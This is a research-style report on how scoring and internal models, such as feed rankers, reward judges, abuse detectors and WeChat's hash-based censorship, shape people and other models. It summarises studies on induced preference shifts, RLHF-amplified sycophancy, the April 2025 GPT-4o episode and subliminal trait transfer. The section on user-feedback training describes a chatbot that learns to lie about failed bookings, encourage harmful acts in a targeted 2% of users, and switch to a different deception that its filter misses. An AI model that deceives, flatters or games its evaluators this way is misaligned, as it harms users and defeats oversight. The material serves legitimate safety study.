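| Velez and colleagues | Hidden persuasion, eight weeks | Support for basic income | 0.034 standard deviations |

Eight weeks of hidden persuasion by a chatbot had about a tenth of the effect of one open conversation. The chatbot had few chances to bring up basic income and did so in only 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the group never encountered the subject. People who had more of these conversations were no more persuaded, perhaps because a passing mention is much weaker than a sustained argument.

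The ranked feed's effect was about three and a half times that of the hidden chatbot, but this does not show that rankers are more persuasive in general, because the confidence intervals overlap and the outcomes differ. The chatbot argued against people's existing views, while the feed mainly moved people who were probably already open to conservative posts. About half the posts on the ranked feed were political, so it had far more chances to influence people than the chatbot did. Still, the comparison does not support the assumption that a system that doesn't talk to people must influence them less than one that does.

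A chatbot's hidden persuasion leaves evidence in its text. Velez and colleagues note that outsiders could detect it by asking a chatbot the same questions over time, and their participants rated the persuasive version as more biased. A ranked feed contains only genuine posts, so to detect persuasion an outsider would have to compare it with the posts the ranker left out.

A developer can also limit what a chatbot claims. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, found that chatbots could raise or lower belief in a conspiracy theory, but that telling them to provide only accurate information made them much less effective at raising it. A ranking system makes no claims of its own, so to set a similar limit its owner would have to check the accuracy of everyone's posts.

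Confinement therefore removes the large effect of a sustained, persuasive conversation. This is valuable if someone might use the model for propaganda, or if people ask it for political advice. Confinement does much less to reduce the smaller effects of everyday exposure, which reach everyone who opens the feed.

### A better score from more predictable people

A ranker can have these effects without aiming to change anyone, but some training methods can favour rankers that do aim to. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) describes a system scored on how well it predicts clicks. The system can improve its score by making better predictions, or by changing its users so that they become easier to predict. The paper calls such a change auto-induced distributional shift, meaning a change in a system's data that the system itself caused.

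Suppose half of a forum's members are partisans, whose clicks the ranker predicts correctly 95% of the time, and the other half are generalists, whose clicks it predicts correctly 60% of the time. Its overall accuracy is 77.5%. If the generalists get bored with the feed and leave, accuracy rises to 95%, even though its predictions for the partisans are no better than before.

Ordinary training usually does not find this shortcut, because it corrects each prediction without accounting for that prediction's effect on later data. Krueger and colleagues built a simple test of this. At each step, a program predicts two random numbers that both average zero, so its best guess for each is zero. But if it guesses more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number will be exactly zero at the next step. Guessing that high makes the program less accurate now but makes its next task easier.

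Programs with ordinary training passed the test by guessing zero. Many failed when the researchers added population-based training, which runs several copies of a program, regularly replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best, and randomly adjusts their settings. This selection rewards a copy for its results over time, including results that its own influence helped produce.

In a simulated news service, showing users an article increased their interest in its topic, and bored users left. Population-based training made the recommender more accurate, but it also changed users' interests faster and further. This extra change appeared only in recommenders that were right more than 60% of the time, so a weaker one might look safe until someone makes it more accurate.

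These were simplified simulations, and the researchers built the influence into them. Still, a company that tests several rankers for a month and keeps the one with the most engagement is making a similar selection, even if each ranker is trained only to get the next click.

Krueger and colleagues tried to remove the system's incentive to change its users by moving each copy of the system to a different set of users at every step, so that no copy would benefit from changes it had caused. This worked in the simple tests but not in the news service.

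### Predictions that come true because someone made them

A ranker can also change its users through ordinary retraining. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) studies predictions that affect what they predict. In its example, a bank expects a customer to default, so it charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely.

One of their examples, a biased coin, also works for a forum. Suppose that without a ranker, members open 70% of the political threads they see. The ranker gives threads with higher predictions a better position, which leads more people to open them. If the ranker predicts a share of 0.5 + θ, the actual share is

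0.5 + μ + εθ,

where μ is the members' own preference and ε is the strength of the ranker's effect. Let μ = 0.2 and ε = 0.2. The owner trains the ranker, puts it to use, and retrains it on the new clicks.

| Version | Predicted share | Actual share |
|---|---|---|
| First | 70% | 74% |
| Second | 74% | 74.8% |
| Third | 74.8% | 74.96% |
| After many rounds | 75% | 75% |

The process settles at θ = μ/(1 − ε) = 0.25. Perdomo and colleagues call this performative stability, meaning that the model is the best one for the data its own use produces, so retraining changes nothing. The owner sees that the ranker's predictions are exactly right, but can't tell from those figures that it caused five of the 75 points. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) makes the general point that a predictor can shape outcomes and still pass tests of accuracy.

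The ranker with the lowest error has θ = μ/(1 − 2ε), or about 0.33, and is different from the stable ranker. It predicts 83.3%, while the actual share is 76.7%. Its predictions are too high, but they make members' behaviour more uniform and so easier to predict. The average squared error is 0.1833, compared with 0.1875 for the stable ranker. Selecting rankers by their results in use, as in the experiments on hidden incentives, would favour rankers that overpredict in this way.

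Retraining does not always settle. Perdomo and colleagues prove that it does if

ε < γ/β.

Here ε limits how far the data can shift for a given change in the model's weights. γ is the minimum curvature of the loss as the weights change, and β limits how quickly the slope of the loss changes with the weights or the data. A strongly curved loss has one clear best model, so small shifts in the data move that model only a little. Each round of retraining multiplies the distance to the stable point by at most εβ/γ. In the forum example, each round removes 80% of the remaining distance.

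If the condition fails, the model's predictions may swing back and forth forever. For example, a traffic app might predict an empty road, which every driver then takes, so it next predicts a jam and everyone stays away. The theorem also doesn't cover most large neural networks, because their losses do not have the simple curved shape it requires.

Even when retraining settles, that doesn't show whether members are better off at 75% than at 70%. *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems* (2024) points out that the framework leaves out the case where nobody uses a model, so it cannot define the effect of introducing one. An owner who wants to know how the ranker has affected people needs to compare outcomes with and without it.

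### Penalising a ranker for changing tastes

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, propose making such a comparison before a new ranker goes into use:

1. Train a model of users on records of what earlier rankers showed them and what they chose.
2. Use it to simulate how people's preferences would change under the new ranker.
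3. Simulate how they would change if people saw a random selection instead. This stands in for having no ranker.
4. Train the new ranker to choose items that people would value with their current preferences, with the preferences they started with, and with those they would have developed under the random selection.

If u_t is a person's preferences at time t, u_0 the original ones and u_t^random those under random selection, the ranker maximises the expected total of

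value(u_t) + ν₁ value(u_0) + ν₂ value(u_t^random).

The weights ν₁ and ν₂ set the penalty for moving people away from the two reference points. Carroll and colleagues tested this on simulated users, whose true preferences they knew. They compared a recommender that maximises engagement at each step with one that plans ahead to maximise total engagement.

| Recommender | Value by current preferences (engagement) | Value by original preferences | Value by random-selection preferences |
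|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Plans ahead | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Plans ahead, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The recommender that planned ahead without a penalty got the most engagement by shifting users' preferences to ones that were easy to satisfy. Its recommendations had slightly negative value when judged by the users' original preferences. The penalty largely prevented this, but engagement fell by 30%, which would matter to a company that depends on advertising.

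These figures come from recommenders trained on the true simulated users. When Carroll and colleagues trained the penalised recommender on their learned model of users instead, it did almost as well. The learned model overestimated the unpenalised recommender's total on the three measures, giving 8.91 when the true total was 6.33, but it still ranked the two recommenders in the right order.

The researchers designed their simulated users so that the ranking system would benefit from manipulating them, and real preferences are much more complicated. The reference point is also debatable. Someone who discovers a love of chess through a feed has moved away from their original preferences, and the penalty treats that as a potential harm.

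### An oracle that earns nothing from its influence

Another approach is to score a system only when it cannot have influenced the result. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, designed it for an imagined superintelligent oracle, an AI that can only answer questions. They assume the worst, that the oracle would manipulate its readers if this earned a higher reward. Their counterfactual oracle works like this:

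1. Someone asks a question whose answer software can check later, such as a company's profit next year.
2. The oracle gives an answer, o.
3. With a small probability, the system hides the answer from everyone. Software waits for the true value, F, and rewards the oracle for being close to it.
4. Otherwise, the system shuts the oracle down with a reward of zero. Only then do people read the answer.

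The oracle's reward is R = I × S(F, o), where I is 1 if its answer stays hidden and 0 if people read it, and S scores the answer o against the actual outcome F. S can be −(F − o)², which is highest on average when o is the expected value of F. The oracle therefore does best by predicting what will happen if nobody reads its answer. It gains nothing by manipulating readers, because the reward is zero whenever someone reads the answer.

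Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the idea with a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. If nobody saw the prediction, a company earned its normal profit. If investors saw it, the company earned 70% of its normal profit plus 60% of the prediction. For a company with a normal profit of 6, the network learns to predict 6. Once investors read this, the profit becomes 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 6 = 7.8.

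An ordinary predictor, retrained on what happens after people read its answers, would settle at 10.5, because 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5. That prediction would be exactly right, and it would have added 4.5 to the company's profit. The counterfactual oracle has no incentive to influence investors, but its public prediction still influences them, though less than the ordinary predictor's would, and is wrong by 1.8.

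The design needs a lot of data because the oracle learns only from hidden answers. If the system hides one answer in 100, then 10,000 questions provide 100 training examples. Hiding a larger share speeds up learning, but more of the people who ask get no answer.

This method also limits which questions people can ask. The oracle can learn whether a medical treatment works only if someone tests the treatment when the oracle's answer is hidden. People also must not ask a second oracle the same question after the first one's answer is hidden, because the first would then be predicting a world in which people had read the second's answer.

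For warnings, the counterfactual answer is often the useful one, because someone who asks about a future danger wants to know what will happen if nobody acts, so that they can prevent it. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes a later version that hides answers only inside the system's model of the world. No real answers need to be hidden, but the result is only as good as that model.

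A forum owner could apply this idea by sometimes showing members a chronological feed and scoring the ranker's predictions only on those visits. Members wouldn't see the ranker's order for that visit, so it couldn't affect the clicks used for scoring. But earlier ranked feeds would still have shaped members' tastes and the accounts they follow. To remove that influence from the score, the owner would have to learn only from the clicks of members who had never used the ranked feed.

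## Can a model that only gives scores shape a model that speaks?

A confined model can also influence people through a second model that talks to them. If a forum's owner trains a chatbot to write answers that the forum's abuse detector or ranker scores highly, the chatbot will learn whatever those scores reward. It can pick up obvious preferences, such as one for flattery. In experiments, even a judge model's preference for a particular animal has passed to another model through scores for meaningless strings, though the effects were tiny.

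### From ratings to sentences

Public ratings usually reach a chatbot's text in three steps:

1. Users choose the better of two answers, or press a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button.
2. The developer trains a model to predict these ratings. For each answer y it gives a number r(y), the reward signal, which tells the chatbot in training how good the answer was.
3. The chatbot writes answers, and the training software makes the ones with high rewards more likely.

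A judge is a model that scores another model's outputs during training. The judge in step 2 writes no text, and the public never interacts with it.

For comparisons, developers commonly choose the rewards so that the probability of people preferring answer y to answer y′ is

1 / (1 + e^−(r(y) − r(y′))).

If people prefer one kind of answer 60% of the time, its reward is higher by log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. Step 3 then turns this modest lean into a stronger one. Training normally balances a high reward against staying close to the original chatbot. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse the ideal result of this trade-off, in which the new probability of an answer is proportional to

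(old probability) × e^(βr),

where β sets how hard the training pushes towards reward.

Suppose a forum's chatbot agrees with 30% of users' mistaken claims and corrects the rest. If all agreeing answers get one reward and all corrections another, training changes the rate of agreement like this:

| Strength of training, β | Raters prefer agreement 60% of the time | Raters prefer agreement 40% of the time |
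|---|---|---|
| 0 (no training) | 30% | 30% |
| 1 | 39% | 22% |
| 2 | 49% | 16% |
| 5 | 76% | 5% |

Shapira and colleagues tested how often real reward models favour replies that agree with a user who is wrong, which is a form of sycophancy. They took many questions in which a user suggests a wrong answer, and for each one they generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user. The agreeing replies got the higher average reward on roughly 30 to 40% of the questions.

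They then had a chatbot write several replies to each question and kept the one with the highest reward. As the number of candidates grew, the chosen reply agreed more often if the reward favoured agreement and less often if it favoured correction.

Shapira and colleagues also suspect, but haven't tested, that ratings favour agreement more when the person who asked the question rates the answer, because people with a mistaken belief tend to prefer answers that agree with it. If this is true, a thumbs-up button is a worse source of rewards than independent raters, since the person pressing it is nearly always the person who asked.

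### GPT-4o in April 2025

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which then had 500 million weekly users. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data from ChatGPT. OpenAI believes the changes in the update together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been "holding sycophancy in check".

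The account doesn't include the weight of each signal, but an invented example shows how a small change in the weights could matter. Suppose a flattering answer scores −1 on the primary signal and +3 on the thumbs signal. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, its total is −0.2, so training discourages it. With weights of 0.7 and 0.3, its total is +0.2, so training encourages it.

In OpenAI's tests before the release, the model did well on the standard evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process, and it chose to launch based on the users' reactions, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

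The A/B test was very unlikely to catch the problem. OpenAI says it judges such tests by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. If people like flattery enough to distort the training signal, a flattering model will also do well on a test that measures what they like.

By Sunday the company saw that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

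The thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings may not have been the only cause. OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. The fuller account of 2 May attributed the sycophancy to a combination of changes, including better use of memory and fresher data, each of which had looked beneficial by itself. It calls this an early assessment and reports no experiment that separates the causes.

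Some independent evidence supports the suspicion about memory. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, gave 14 models a short profile of an imaginary user just before that user's message. On average, the models agreed inappropriately 7 percentage points more often. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini.

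### Do people's ratings favour flattery?

Bhattacharjee and colleagues also checked whether people preferred agreement in three public collections of ratings. They had a language model score how much each answer agreed with the user and judge whether the user's claim was valid. The gap in the table is the share of comparisons in which people preferred the answer that agreed more with the user, minus the share in which they preferred the one that agreed less.

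| Collection | Who rated the answers | Gap on all claims | Gap on invalid moral or personal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers playing the user | +10.6 points | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | Real users of a public site | +8.6 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | +1.5 | −2.3 |

The overall preference for agreement is weak, and much of it is harmless because many of the users were right. But real Chatbot Arena users strongly preferred responses that agreed with invalid moral or personal claims, where agreement does harm. This result comes from only one part of the data, so it may be less stable than the overall gap.

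Preference ratings are probably not the main source of sycophancy in every chatbot. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) measured sycophancy at each training stage of three open models, using three tests. Before preference training, the models' sycophancy scores were already at least 92% of what they were afterwards. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average.

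This is compatible with the analysis by Shapira and colleagues. If the reward favours agreement on some questions and correction on others, training can make a chatbot more sycophantic on the first kind without raising its average sycophancy. Yang and colleagues also didn't study a company that trains on its own users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so their result is weak evidence about whether OpenAI's diagnosis was correct.

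### Training for approval and nothing else

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested what happens when user approval is the main reward. They started with Llama 3 8B, a chatbot with ordinary safety training, and had it talk to simulated users who gave thumbs up or down. They trained it on those ratings, had the updated model talk to users again, and repeated the cycle until the ratings stopped rising.

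Within a few rounds it had learned several ways to win approval:

- With users who wanted support for drug use, theft or violence, it learned to encourage them.
- When a booking tool failed, it learned to tell users that the booking had succeeded, because they couldn't see the error.
- With users who held political opinions, it learned to agree even with extreme ones.

In the first version of the experiment, all users rewarded harmful behaviour, which is unrealistic. Williams and colleagues therefore repeated the counselling conversations with only 2% of users rewarding it and the other 98% preferring good advice. The chatbot learned to use what users revealed about themselves to tell the two groups apart. It gave harmful encouragement to the 2% and sensible advice to everyone else.

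Average scores hide this kind of fault. The chatbot trained with 2% susceptible users scored no worse than the original on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity. Public ratings also make the fault easier to learn than paid ratings do, because users describe their own situation in the conversations they rate, while a chatbot usually has no information about the paid annotator who will score its answer.

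The obvious fixes had mixed results. Adding safety examples did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when they made up 75% of the training data, though it improved the chatbot's scores on the standard tests. Using a second language model to remove harmful conversations before each round often helped, but in the booking task the chatbot switched to a different deception. It stopped lying about bookings and instead tried to talk people out of travelling, which the second model was less likely to catch.

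No real person took part, and a small language model simulated most of the users, so the experiment can't be used to estimate how often a commercial chatbot would behave this way. The 2% result matters more than the extreme examples because any large service will have a few users who reward bad advice.

### Comparing answers in groups

Many developers now use judges in group-relative training. For each prompt, the chatbot writes a group of answers, and the judge scores each one. The software then replaces each score r_i with

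A_i = (r_i − group's mean) / group's standard deviation.

It makes answers with a positive A more likely and answers with a negative A less likely.

If four answers score 6, 7, 7 and 8, their values of A are about −1.41, 0, 0 and 1.41. Adding ten points to every score doesn't change these values. Shrinking the differences barely changes them either, so scores of 6.99, 7, 7 and 7.01 give almost the same values. A judge whose scores differ only slightly can therefore change the chatbot about as much as one whose scores differ widely, if nothing else separates the answers.

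The preference may come from the judge's instructions. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked Claude Opus to write scoring guides for values such as supportiveness and social harmony, without mentioning sycophancy. The guide for social harmony included an instruction for the judge to reward answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

They then trained a small Llama model with group-relative training on 20 such guides. For comparison, they trained it on 20 guides that favoured the opposite values. After 1,000 steps, the first group of models agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of cases and the second in 36.9%. The first group's rate was higher for all 20 values, and the difference was largest for supportiveness, at 6 points.

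The researchers had picked those values because they expected them to cause trouble. With 20 values picked at random, the difference went in both directions. A badly worded guide can therefore make a chatbot more sycophantic, but the experiment doesn't show that the average guide does.

From GPT-5.1 onwards, OpenAI's models mentioned goblins and gremlins unusually often. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, a reward signal for ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality accidentally favoured metaphors about such creatures. That personality produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions, which also spread to other modes.

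OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* says that the company removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data. But OpenAI had already started training GPT-5.5, which mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did, even though GPT-5.5 never had the Nerdy personality. Removing a faulty reward from future training doesn't fix a model that has already learned from it.

### A favourite animal in the scores

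Anyone reading ChatGPT's answers could notice the goblins. A trait is harder to notice when it leaves no visible trace in the training material. Researchers first found a model passing on such a trait through text, and called this subliminal learning. They told one model, the teacher, that it loved owls, and had it write sequences of numbers. After they trained a second model, the student, on those numbers, the student named owls as its favourite animal more often.

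Kim and Choi (2026), in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, asked whether scores alone could do the same. The student in their experiment never sees anything the judge writes:

1. The student writes eight lists of invented words, or eight lists of numbers such as 3.14. The rules forbid animal names.
2. The judge scores each list by how likely it would be to write that list itself.
3. Group-relative training makes the student more likely to write the lists with the higher scores.
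4. After 80 steps, the researchers measure the student's preference between two animals.

Kim and Choi made the judge by copying the student's original model and giving the copy a favourite animal, through either an instruction or extra training. Each student had a twin that trained under a judge with a different favourite. Comparing the twins matters because both also changed for reasons unrelated to animals, usually by much more than the effect of the judge's favourite.

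The experiment had 48 settings, combining two student models, two ways of giving the judge its favourite animal, two kinds of list and six pairs of animals. In two settings, the students produced too many invalid lists to continue. In 17, the student's preference moved towards the judge's animal at a false-discovery rate of 5%, meaning that about one in 20 such findings should be a fluke. Six of those 17 settings used only numbers. In most of the others, the researchers could not establish an effect, though there may have been one.

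The effects were small. Kim and Choi measured how much more likely the student thought the name "elephant" than "tiger" when completing sentences about its favourite animal. If B is the logarithm of that ratio, averaged over 40 sentences, the transfer is

S = ½[(change in B under the elephant judge) − (change in B under the tiger judge)].

With a typical effect of S = 0.035, the ratio differs between the twins by a factor of e^(2S), or about 1.07. If these were the only two possible answers and one twin chose the elephant 50% of the time, the other would choose it 51.7% of the time.

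Most of these shifts never appeared in the students' answers. Kim and Choi sampled answers in 12 settings. In two, the twins' choices differed in the judge's direction, by about 1 and 2 percentage points, but neither difference was statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests. One reason is that a student can become more likely to write "sloth" inside a sentence without becoming more likely to open a reply with "Sloth".

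### How the trait gets through

The lists contained a pattern, but not one that a reader would connect with an animal. Judges of invented words tended to favour letters from their own animal's name. Judges of numbers favoured larger or smaller numbers depending on the animal. Telling a judge to hate the animal mostly left its preference for larger or smaller numbers unchanged, so the presence of the animal's name mattered more than the feeling the judge was told to have.

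But a preference for certain letters doesn't make a student like elephants unless the two are connected inside the student. To a first approximation, one step of training changes B by an amount proportional to

A₁k₁ + A₂k₂ + … + A₈k₈,

where k_i measures how closely making list i more likely goes together with making "elephant" more likely than "tiger". The trait passes on if the judge tends to give high scores to lists with high values of k. It fails to pass on if the judge's favourite lists have nothing to do with the student's internal link to elephants, and it can even reverse.

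Kim and Choi confirmed that the scores were responsible by having both judges score every list and training the twins on only the average of the two scores. The twins still learned the task and changed about as much overall, but the transfer disappeared in both settings tested. In another test, replacing the scores with ranks from one to eight made no detectable difference, so the order of the lists was enough for the transfer to occur.

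Kim and Choi's most reassuring result is that they detected no transfer in any of the 46 settings where the judge came from another model family. They also found none in 16 further tests with larger judges, even from the student's own family. The link between lists and animals differs from model to model, which may explain these results. The judges still preferred some lists to others, but they favoured different lists.

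### Rude and harsh judges

The same method partly works with traits a developer would want to avoid. Kim and Choi told judges to love being rude, harsh or persuasive, and compared them with judges told to love being polite, gentle or neutral. The students again wrote only invented words and numbers.

At the end of training, six of 12 settings showed a reliable shift, four in the judge's direction and two in the opposite direction. In one of those two, the student of a judge that favoured rudeness leaned towards politeness compared with its twin. The clearest effect came from a harsh judge, whose student became more likely to describe itself as harsh. In three settings, the students' implied choices between descriptions of themselves also shifted in the judge's direction at some stage of training, by up to one percentage point.

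The experiment didn't measure whether a model that describes itself as harsh also insults users. It therefore shows that an unwanted trait can transfer, but not that the trait would make a chatbot noticeably unpleasant.

The judges also differed from a forum's abuse detector in that researchers gave them their traits deliberately, whereas a detector would have to pick up a trait from the public before it could pass one on. Their scores, which were the probabilities of whole lists, contained much more detail than a mark for abuse. The students had fewer than 2 billion parameters. Nobody has yet shown that a classifier trained on public data passes on a hidden trait this way.

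A forum owner has more reason to worry about visible biases. One of the detectors examined earlier flagged 46% of inoffensive tweets in African American English and 9% of those in white-aligned English. Suppose an owner uses it to penalise a chatbot's answers, and the chatbot writes a harmless answer in each dialect. If the detector's errors are independent, it will penalise only the African American English answer about 42% of the time and only the white-aligned English answer about 5% of the time. Training would steer the chatbot away from African American English even without a subtle statistical link.

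### Choosing what another model reads

A model can also shape another by selecting existing examples for its training data. Quality and toxicity filters do this openly, and they change how toxic a generator's text is. Logit-linear selection is a covert way to do this. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) describes and tests it.

It starts with an existing collection of prompts, each with a preferred and a rejected answer. The selecting model computes how much more likely it finds the preferred answer than the rejected one, first with a hidden instruction such as "You love owls" and then without it. In logarithms, the score of a pair is

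w = (advantage with the instruction) − (advantage without it).

If the preferred answer's advantage is 1.2 with the instruction and 0.7 without it, the pair scores 0.5. The method keeps the highest-scoring pairs and trains the student on them. Each pair may look harmless, and the selecting model wrote none of them, but together the pairs favour answers that someone who loves owls would be slightly more likely to give.

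Feng and colleagues found that students could acquire the hidden preference this way. The result depended on the training settings, and the preference did not transfer when the penalty for moving away from the original model was weak. An ordinary quality filter doesn't search for pairs that support a hidden instruction, so its accidental effects are probably weaker. Still, if a forum owner lets a detector choose the chatbot's training text, the detector influences the chatbot, even if the chatbot never receives a score.

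### How general is subliminal learning?

Most of the evidence on hidden traits comes from students trained on a teacher's text, and researchers disagree about how widely it applies. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) argues that the transfer of hidden traits depends on a training shortcut called LoRA, or low-rank adaptation, which leaves a model's weights unchanged and trains a small addition to them. The "rank" of the addition limits how many independent directions the change can have.

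Nief and colleagues found that transfer was strongest at intermediate ranks and vanished when they trained all the weights. Transfer also depended on the conversation's opening instructions. In one test, a student named wolves in 50% of answers when it had the same opening instructions as in training and in 13% when it had none, compared with 9% for the original model.

Feng and colleagues dispute the first part. Lower ranks need larger training steps, and when they adjusted the step size for each rank, transfer was strongest at the lowest rank and fell steadily as rank increased. After training on about 26,000 number sequences from a teacher that favored cats, a rank-1 student named cats 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a student whose weights were all trained.

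They don't think LoRA itself is the cause, because penalizing large changes to the weights had a similar effect, as did more data. Training all the weights also produced transfer, but needed far more examples. If that is right, a company can't assume it is safe just because it doesn't use LoRA, particularly if it trains on a lot of another model's output.

An independent replication supports the basic finding, but the effect did not appear in every case. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría, 2026) covers three models, with a large effect in Qwen, a smaller one in Gemma and almost none in Ministral. In one extreme case, training on number sequences raised the share of Qwen's answers that named Donald Trump as its favourite politician from 0.06% to about 78%. But students trained on numbers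 from teachers with a preference for elephants, dogs or tigers became less likely to name those animals.

A student may also pick up a different trait from its teacher's. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, Zhao and Zhong (2026) trained students on the output of teachers with a favourite colour, city or animal, and measured the change in the students' preference for 30 possible answers in each category. In 75% of 900 cases, some other answer gained more than the teacher's favourite. For example, a teacher that favoured emerald could increase a student's preference for green more than for emerald.

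These findings make the small and irregular effects of scores less surprising, since even full text transfers some traits strongly and others not at all. They don't show how large the effect of scores could become with bigger models or longer training.

### Reducing the influence

The simplest way to keep hidden traits from passing from the judge to the chatbot is to build them on different base models. Kim and Choi did not detect transfer between model families, which supports this precaution, though only for small models and short training. So a forum owner would do better not to build the detector and the chatbot on the same open model, even if that is convenient.

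A different base model doesn't help with flattery, because the preference comes from the raters and any competent judge will learn it. The owner can instead audit the rewards. Shapira and colleagues' test needs only questions with known mistakes, answers that agree with the mistakes, answers that correct them, and the judge's scores for both. If the agreeing answers score higher, they propose subtracting a penalty λ from the reward whenever the chatbot endorses a false belief. In the earlier example, where raters preferred agreement 60% of the time, a penalty of 0.41 would cancel the advantage exactly and hold agreement at 30%.

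In practice, the penalty depends on software that can recognise agreement, including agreement expressed through tone or omission. A chatbot in training may find forms of agreement that the software misses, much as the booking assistant found a deception that its filter did not detect.

An owner should also keep scores for different purposes separate, as Meta did when it balanced its model of "Love" reactions with one that penalised harmful answers. OpenAI also had a balancing signal, but its account suggests that this signal lost influence after other changes. A developer who adds a signal based on public approval therefore needs to retest the whole combination, even if each change has passed its own test.

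Auditing for hidden traits is harder. In Kim and Choi's experiment, the trait accounted for only 0.4 to 4% of the judges' effect, so someone who looked at average scores would miss it. They propose checking a judge before training by giving it opposite instructions, such as loving rudeness and loving politeness, and measuring whether the difference in its scores lines up with the student's own leanings. In tests with rude, harsh and persuasive judges, the check correctly identified three settings with no transfer and predicted the initial direction of transfer in the other nine. But some of those nine later reversed, and the check covers only traits that somebody thought to name.

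Tests before release can catch what the audits miss. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy, treat personality and honesty problems as reasons to block a launch, and give more weight to testers' impressions even when the metrics look good. OpenAI's alignment blog also describes a test of whether a model is working for its grader instead of its user. Researchers train the model to believe that the grader rewards the opposite of what the user wants, then see which one it satisfies.

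General tests will still miss a chatbot that misbehaves with only 2% of users. Williams and colleagues recommend looking for this fault by inspecting the chatbot's answers in the kinds of conversation it was trained on, including those with its most suggestible users. Outside evaluators usually can't do this, because only the developer has those conversations.

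## Do the effects of an internal model stay inside the company?

A model that its developer keeps for internal use can still affect outsiders, even though they can't query it. How it affects them depends on what the developer uses it for, and the term "internal model" covers at least three very different uses.

| Internal use | What it could be on the forum | How its effects reach outsiders |
|---|---|---|
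| A scoring tool inside a product | The abuse detector hides comments | Decisions about users |
| An assistant that staff consult | A chatbot drafts code and moderation rules for employees | Code and advice that staff adopt |
| An agent with tools and network access | A program closes accounts and updates the forum's servers by itself | Direct action on the forum's computers, or on someone else's |

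Any of them can also affect later models, whether by scoring their answers in training or by helping staff to build them.

### How files from abroad fed WeChat's censorship

WeChat, a messaging app run by the Chinese company Tencent, censors accounts registered with mainland Chinese phone numbers. Researchers at the University of Toronto had found no such censorship between accounts registered elsewhere. But Citizen Lab's *We Chat, They Watch* (2020) showed that files shared only among accounts registered outside China still helped WeChat censor accounts registered in China.

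The system worked roughly like this:

1. WeChat computes a file's hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anything in the file changes.
2. If the hash is on a list of known sensitive files, WeChat blocks the file at once.
3. If it isn't, software analyses the content, for example by comparing an image with blacklisted images and checking any text in it. This usually happens after the file has arrived.
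4. If the software finds the file sensitive, it adds the hash to the list, and WeChat blocks the file from then on.

Surveillance is invisible if nothing gets blocked, so the researchers used the list to detect it. They wrote a document that named Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China, and added random characters to give it a new hash. They sent it to a group chat in which every account had a Canadian phone number, then to a group that included an account registered in China. WeChat never blocked a new document immediately, so an immediate block in the second group meant that WeChat had analysed the file when it was sent to the first.

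They did the same with a cartoon in memory of the dissident Liu Xiaobo.

| What the researchers sent to the account in China | Blocked at once after sharing among outside accounts | Blocked at once without earlier sharing |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitive documents | 3 of 3 | 0 of at least 100 |
| Sensitive images | 60 of 60 | 49 of 60 |
| Harmless images with the hash of a sensitive one | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |

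The result for sensitive images is less clear than the others because WeChat had become able to block some new images immediately. The test in the last row avoids this problem. The researchers used a known weakness in WeChat's hash function to make pairs of images, one sensitive and one harmless, with the same hash. They shared only the sensitive image among the outside accounts and sent only the harmless one to the account in China. The only reason WeChat could have had to block the harmless image was the hash it had recorded earlier.

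Recalling a document did not stop WeChat from blocking it later. WeChat's support pages advised European users to use its recall feature to remove personal information from chats. Citizen Lab recalled ten documents immediately after sending them, five of them from an account with a Belgian number. An hour later, the researchers sent the same documents to the account in China, and WeChat blocked all ten.

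WeChat's censorship software helped determine what people in China could receive, even though it generated no text and no user could query it. It did this partly on the basis of private messages between people elsewhere, who had no way to notice because their own messages arrived normally. WeChat also didn't tell the people it censored.

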